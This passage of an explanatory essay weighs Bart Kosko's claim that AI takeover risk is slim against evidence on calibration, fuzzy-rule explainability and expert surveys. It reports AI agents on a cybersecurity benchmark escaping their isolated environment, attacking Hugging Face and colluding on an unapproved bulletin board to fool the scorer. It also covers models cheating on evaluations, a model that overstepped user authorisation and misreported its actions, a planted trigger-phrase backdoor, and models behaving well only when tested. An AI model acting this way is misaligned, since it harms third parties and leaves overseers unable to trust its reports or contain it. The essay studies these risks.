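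A more serious case happened in July 2026, when, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym escaped from their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the benchmark's automatic scorer. Nothing in this account suggests that they sought power for its own sake. They did all this for a test score, which is roughly how Bostrom and Russell would expect trouble to start.

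Two months later OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had planned to release it in October. *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it kept to what the user had authorised and one of whether it reported its actions accurately. So a newer model can be less obedient than an older one. But OpenAI found the problem in testing and held the model back. GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, then had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table. Kosko could reasonably take this as an example of developers correcting a problem.

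User reports of everyday use are less alarming. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents. An AI classifier rated 79% of them as negligible or minor and 121 (3.4%) as severe, meaning the harm was irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the reports or counted the runs in which nothing went wrong, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

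It is debatable how much any of this bears on the likelihood of a takeover. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) presents the argument that small-scale cheating is a warning about settings where more is at stake. This argument has some support. According to Faisal, Anthropic found in August that models which learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But deleting a colleague's file is very different from holding on to power against the efforts of whole governments, and the Gray Swan scenarios don't test for the latter. A low score also doesn't prove that a model is safe, since a model that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests.

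The results do count against Kosko's inference. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash both consist of additions and multiplications, yet one cheated in 0.8% of runs and the other in 62.8%. The arithmetic they have in common can't explain that difference. The gap is also mildly good news, because it suggests that cheating depends heavily on how developers train their models and isn't an unavoidable result of capability.

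### How could anyone know that the risk is slim?

Expert confidence is a poor guide to a technology that doesn't exist yet. The title of Russell's reply, *Of myths and moonshine*, refers to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows how quickly a confident dismissal can become outdated, though, as Russell acknowledged, it doesn't show that AI will be dangerous.

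Kosko has himself written well about bad estimates of rare events. *Lamplight Probabilities* (Kosko, 2013) takes its title from the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the dark but looks for them under a lamp, because that is where the light is. Kosko complained that scientists and engineers rely on five familiar probability models and often don't check whether the data fit. The most familiar is the normal bell curve. Other bell curves have thicker tails, so they give extreme events a much higher chance. He blamed the normal curve for financial engineers' underestimates of loan defaults before the financial crisis.

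The Cauchy curve is a standard example of a thick tail. It is also symmetric and bell-shaped, but the chance of a value above 4 is very different:

- Standard normal curve: about 0.00003, or 1 in 32,000.
- Standard Cauchy curve: 1/2 − arctan(4)/π ≈ 0.078, or 1 in 13.

The second figure is about 2,500 times the first, partly because the standard Cauchy curve is also wider in the middle. If we stretch the normal curve until half of its values lie between −1 and 1, as they do for the Cauchy, its chance of a value above 4 rises to about 0.0035, but the Cauchy figure is still 22 times as large. So two people who agree about what usually happens could still disagree enormously about how likely extreme events are.

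The example shows how heavily the estimate of a rare event can depend on the choice of model. It doesn't show that a takeover is likely, and the essay doesn't discuss AI. A model of loan defaults can at least be checked against past defaults. There have been no AI takeovers, so neither Kosko's "pretty slim" nor Christiano's "high risk" comes from a measured frequency. Both are judgements, and Kosko's rests mainly on the training algorithms, the part of AI that people understand best. How a trained system will behave in a new situation is still largely unknown.

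Surveys of experts can't fix this, but they show how far opinions differ. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Respondents gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another group answered a narrower question, about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%.

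A narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one that contains it, so these numbers partly reflect the wording of the questions. The survey also predates the reasoning models and agents of the past two years, and only about 15% of the researchers invited took part. It is better evidence that many AI researchers took the danger seriously than of how large the danger is. Kosko hasn't put a number on "pretty slim". If he meant something like 5%, his estimate would match the median answer to the broader question, and many people would find a 5% chance of that outcome alarming.

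## The dangers Kosko stresses, and how other skeptics compare

Kosko does think AI is dangerous. The dangers he names come from machines that make mistakes and people who misuse them, and none requires a machine with plans of its own.

### Errors nobody can see

Kosko's July 2023 interview dealt mostly with language models' errors. According to Coast to Coast AM, he said the models make many mistakes and cannot detect them. A model produces true and false answers by the same process of picking likely words, so both read equally smoothly. He called deferring to such a system "very dangerous".

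He also warned that "we don't know what it's forgotten when we teach it something new". A network forgets because new training changes parameters that its earlier answers depend on. Suppose a tiny network outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights at 0.5. It correctly outputs 1 for the input (1, 1). It outputs 0.5 for (1, 0), and someone trains it to output 1 instead. Only w₁ affects that output, so training raises w₁ to 1. The network now gets (1, 0) right but outputs 1.5 for (1, 1), and nobody will notice the error unless they test (1, 1) again.

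Kosko's remedy is a restore point, an earlier version that people can check the current one against. Developers keep old copies and rerun standard tests, but this catches forgetting only where they have a test for it, and a model with a trillion parameters has learned far more than anyone tests.

Corrupted training data may be even harder to find. Kosko said that someone could slip "hints" into a system that would subtly shift its output. Later research supports this worry. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could teach a model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. That number was enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Such a model behaves normally until someone uses the phrase, so ordinary tests miss the problem. Gibberish is fairly harmless, though, and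 a subtler effect might take more documents.

### Can a language model tell how sure it is?

Kosko's most testable claim is that a language model doesn't report its confidence in an answer and "really can't". He said this is because the people who train the models don't know how to teach them about such errors.

Any chatbot will give a confidence level if asked, and that number is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how close 15 models come to this by asking them 200 multiple-choice questions and requesting a probability with each answer. It used the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. An answer given with 80% confidence scores 0.04 if it is right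 and 0.64 if it is wrong. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% can expect a score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. The one human tester, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367.

The Brier score measures knowledge as well as calibration. A model that got 70% of the answers right and always gave 70% confidence would be perfectly calibrated and still score 0.21, so scoring worse than the random guesser doesn't prove that a model is badly calibrated. But perfect calibration keeps the expected score at or below 0.25, so Flash-Lite's result shows a serious problem.

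Overconfidence is worst on hard questions, where users most need a warning. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 somewhat older models, which were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. In one task, the models received only a person's sex and an age they had reached. The models guessed the age at death and gave the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. American life tables supply the true probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%.

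Reasoning models did much better on this task than ordinary chat models. Michael and colleagues grouped the answers by stated confidence and compared each group's confidence with its accuracy. The average gap was about 4 percentage points for reasoning models and 15 for chat models. When Kosko made his claim in 2023, every public chatbot was an ordinary chat model.

What a model's stated confidence reflects is debatable. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues, much as Kosko might, that the number is just more text, because a model learns how people express confidence and not how often they are right. But *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes experiments that altered signals inside a model to trace where the number comes from. The relevant signals appear next to the answer, before the model states its confidence, and they explain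 variation in the number that word probabilities do not. So the model does seem to evaluate its answer in some way. Small models make little use of this evaluation. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

Researchers also have ways to teach models calibration. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method that trains a model with a simulated listener who accepts or rejects its answers. The method rewards the model when the listener accepts a correct answer and penalizes it when the listener accepts a wrong one or rejects a correct one, so the model benefits from sounding sure only when its answer is right.

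So "really can't" was too strong, even in 2023, since ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which suitably prompted models stated calibrated confidence. Kosko's practical warning has held up better, because a user can't assume that a given model's confidence is reliable, especially on a hard question.

### Misuse, privacy and liability

According to Coast to Coast AM, Kosko said in August 2025 that AI-driven systems were already affecting warfare in Ukraine and the Middle East. In cyberwarfare and other misuse, people with hostile aims use AI to act with more speed and skill. More capable AI makes this worse, so Kosko's forecast of another decade of scaling should increase his concern. Misuse is also hard to separate from loss of control. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 in pursuit of a test score, without any bad actor sending them.

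Kosko worries about privacy when agents give everyone individual legal and accounting help. An agent can't prepare someone's tax return or lawsuit without seeing private records. According to Coast to Coast AM, he added in January 2026 that such agents might swamp the legal system with automated actions. This is plausible, since the cost and trouble of filing a claim now deter many people.

As a lawyer, Kosko has long thought that liability holds back the use of AI. In 2009 he told Coast to Coast AM that medicine would rely more on computers for diagnosis but would probably never fully embrace them because of legal risk. He thought a computer might learn to recognise grounds for an objection in court, but that a mistake could be catastrophic for the case. He considered aviation a better fit because aircraft obey "well-behaved physical dynamics".

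By January 2026 Kosko was discussing a case in which a chatbot had allegedly encouraged a young man's suicide. Courts have rules for defective products and for people who do harm with words, but a chatbot's reply doesn't fit neatly into either category. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product-liability claims against Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and did not decide who was at fault. Kosko also noted that it is hard to program moral limits into AI without introducing bias, so a company can't avoid the problem simply by adding more rules.

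### Fuzzy rules as an audit trail

Kosko's technical answer to the black box is to imitate it with fuzzy rules that people can inspect. A program feeds inputs to a trained network, records the outputs and fits if-then rules to the pairs. For each new input, rule j gets a share pⱼ of the decision, and the output F is the weighted average of the rules' answers cⱼ:

F = Σ pⱼcⱼ

These shares leave an audit trail, so if the output is wrong, the user can see which rule contributed most and change it.

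The rules also provide a measure of uncertainty, the variance:

V = Σ pⱼσⱼ² + Σ pⱼ(cⱼ − F)²

The first sum measures how vague the individual rules are, and the second measures how much their outputs differ. In Kosko's air-conditioner example, where rules with outputs of 20% and 60% of full speed gave a combined output of 28%, the second sum is 0.8 × 8² + 0.2 × 32² = 256, whose square root is 16 percentage points. If both rules had an output of 28%, the combined output would be the same but the second sum would be zero.

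In *Bayesian Pruned Random Rule Foams for XAI*, Panda and Kosko (2021) applied the method to a network that recognised handwritten digits with 96.62% accuracy. They trained 24 sets of fuzzy rules on the network's answers. The combined sets were about 95.9% accurate, and ignoring the 20 sets that contributed least to each image raised the figure to 96.52%.

The rules copy the network's answers, but almost equal accuracy doesn't prove that they reach those answers in the same way. If someone has planted a hidden trigger in the network, the rules will miss it unless the sampled inputs happen to include it. Although a person can read one rule, nobody can take in the thousands that such a system contains.

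The method also takes a lot of computation. Kosko (2018) writes in *Additive Fuzzy Systems* that if each variable has k fuzzy sets, a system with n inputs and p outputs tends to need on the order of kⁿ⁺ᵖ⁻¹ rules. With five sets per variable and one output, that is 25 rules for two inputs and almost 10 million for ten. He adds that tuning a system with only four inputs often proves intractable. Each digit image has 784 inputs, so Panda and Kosko concentrated their rules near the boundaries between digits and left empty regions uncovered. A language model would be a far larger and less orderly system to imitate.

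### The "Agentic Leash"

In January 2026 Kosko and two colleagues put language models to work on his other explainable tool, the fuzzy cognitive map. Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2026), in *The Agentic Leash*, gave a language model three sets of instructions for turning a text into a map:

1. List the nouns and noun phrases in each sentence, replacing pronouns with whatever they refer to.
2. Keep only the nouns for things that can increase or decrease and that affect one another. These become the map's nodes.
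3. Look for a causal link between each pair of nodes, give it a weight from −1 to 1, and quote the words in the text that support it.

The quotations let a reader check every link. The map then runs forward by this rule:

Cⱼ(t+1) = Φ(Σᵢ Cᵢ(t) wᵢⱼ)

Here Cᵢ(t) is the activity of node i at time t, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link from i to j, and Φ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1.

For example, suppose AI hallucinations (false statements by chatbots) increase online misinformation, which in turn increases hallucinations because AI systems train on it. Both links have a weight of 1, and Φ returns 1 for a positive total and 0 otherwise. If only hallucinations are active at the start, the map alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) forever, which is a two-step cycle. If both nodes start active, they stay active.

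Panda and colleagues tested the method on *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, a 2023 essay in the Wall Street Journal by the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro turned one paragraph into a map with 5 nodes and 6 links, while a person's map of the same paragraph had 4 nodes and 5 links. Both maps settled into the same two-step cycle on the four concepts they shared. The match is encouraging, but the test covered only one paragraph and one human map.

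Gemini turned the whole essay into a 15-node map with a four-step cycle. First, people use AI widely and human knowledge grows. Leaders then govern ethically, but risks appear. Next, misinformation spreads and society changes, while education improves and scientists make discoveries. Finally, wide use of AI returns without ethical leadership, and the cycle starts again. The essay never mentions such a cycle, but Panda and colleagues argue that its causal claims imply one. The cycle could be partly a product of the update rule, which changes every node at once. If the two nodes in the hallucination example changed one after the other, they would settle down instead of cycling.

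OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced a 20-node map from the same essay. Panda and colleagues mixed the two maps by adding zeros to each table of weights for the concepts it lacked and then averaging the tables. The mixture had 24 nodes and 52 links, so the two maps shared only 15 + 20 − 24 = 11 concepts. The mixture also gave a different forecast, a two-step cycle between human knowledge and human understanding, so the choice of language model affects what the map predicts.

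An earlier paper, *Causal Autoencoder-like Generation of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps with an LLM Agent* (Panda, Adigun and Kosko, 2025), tested how much of a map is lost when it is put into words. Gemini described a map of the causes of depression, with 14 nodes and 180 links, and then rebuilt the map from the description. The new map had 178 links. When Gemini first rewrote the description to sound more natural, the rebuilt map lost many weak links but kept the strong ones.

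The "leash" in the title refers to a further proposal, in which the map's cycles would direct AI agents to fetch more text, and the new text would change the map. Panda and colleagues describe this loop but didn't simulate it. Their experiments test whether language models can extract causal maps, not whether a powerful agent would stay under control. An agent that chose which text to fetch could influence the map that was supposed to direct it.

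### Other skeptics

Many other experts think people overrate AI, but they disagree about what that implies. Robert Marks, whose book Kosko praised, is an engineer at Baylor University and directs an AI center at the Discovery Institute, a think tank known for promoting intelligent design. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, left Meta in late 2025 to start his own company. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Andrew Ng co-founded Google Brain and the online-course company Coursera.

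| Skeptic | Will scaling keep working? | What do machines lack? | Where is the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosko | Yes, for a decade or more | Understanding and consciousness | Hidden errors, cyberwarfare, misuse |
| Marks | Not as a route to a mind | Abilities that no algorithm can supply | Rivals' weapons, careless design |
| LeCun | Not for language models alone | A model of the physical world, planning | Badly designed systems, control by a few companies |
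| Marcus | It brings gains, but not general intelligence | Reliable reasoning | Unreliable systems, unaccountable companies |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Perhaps, but society will adapt slowly | Power, which people can withhold | Accidents, misuse, concentrated power |
| Ng | Yes, with much of the gain from agents | The breadth to do a whole job | Harmful applications, bad regulation |

LeCun is much more doubtful about scaling than Kosko. In a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times, he called language models a dead end for reaching superintelligence. Part of his argument is that a four-year-old has received about as much data through the eyes as there is in the text used to train a large language model. He estimates that the child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in roughly 2 million bytes a second, or about 10¹⁴ bytes in total. He therefore wants AI to learn how the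 world behaves from video. But bytes are a crude measure, because much of what a child sees is repetitive.

In an interview with the World Science Festival, Marcus said more data would obviously make language models better at approximating how people use words, but would never be enough for artificial general intelligence. AI's mathematical results in 2026 are awkward for anyone who expected these models to stall early. Marcus can reply that the best systems now use programs that calculate or check logic, as he has long recommended. But a proof checker only accepts or rejects a proof, and a neural network still has to find it.

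Marks's objection would apply to a model of any size. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Some problems therefore have no algorithm, and in *Non-Computable You* (2022) Marks argues that no algorithm can produce human creativity or understanding either. Turing's proof doesn't establish this, because nobody has shown that people can solve the problems that computers can't. Kosko's praise for the book is also odd, because if Marks is right, replacing a brain with chips running programs would destroy the mind that Kosko hopes to preserve.

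Narayanan and Kapoor offer a better reason for calm than Kosko's arithmetic. They expect companies, laws and habits to slow the adoption of AI, just as factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. That would give people time to keep control through audits, monitoring and limits on what AI systems may do. Their argument depends on people using that time and withholding power from AI systems.

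Ng thinks safety depends on the application. In 2024 he compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and argued that governments should regulate the blender rather than the motor. This view fits Kosko's worry about bad actors, but it fits the attack on Hugging Face less well, because nobody had designed an application to carry it out.

These experts' doubts about AI don't predict their views on regulation. In 2024, LeCun and Ng opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Marcus, who thinks less of the technology than Ng does, supported it. He wants strict rules because people may rely on machines that don't work properly, a concern close to Kosko's 2023 warning. In *The Case for Killer Robots* (2020), Marks urges the United States to develop autonomous weapons because its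 rivals will. The engineer Donald Wunsch, a guest on Marks's podcast, sees the greatest dangers in human misuse, poor policy and concentrated power, according to Mind Matters.

Skeptics who doubt that AI will take over can also support precautions against it. LeCun has dismissed fears of human extinction, but in August 2025 he wrote that designers should hardwire AI systems to pursue only the objectives people give them, within guardrails that include submission to humans. Someone would still have to write those objectives without leaving out anything important, which is the difficulty Russell described.

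Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers, because that would concentrate power. But in November 2025 they published a joint statement with members of the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI could escape human control within a few years. Both sides agreed that aligning AI with human aims is an unsolved problem, that AI should not control critical systems, and that transparency and auditing would help. Kosko wants an audit trail for black boxes, and he could accept all of these points while still calling the risk of a takeover "pretty slim".
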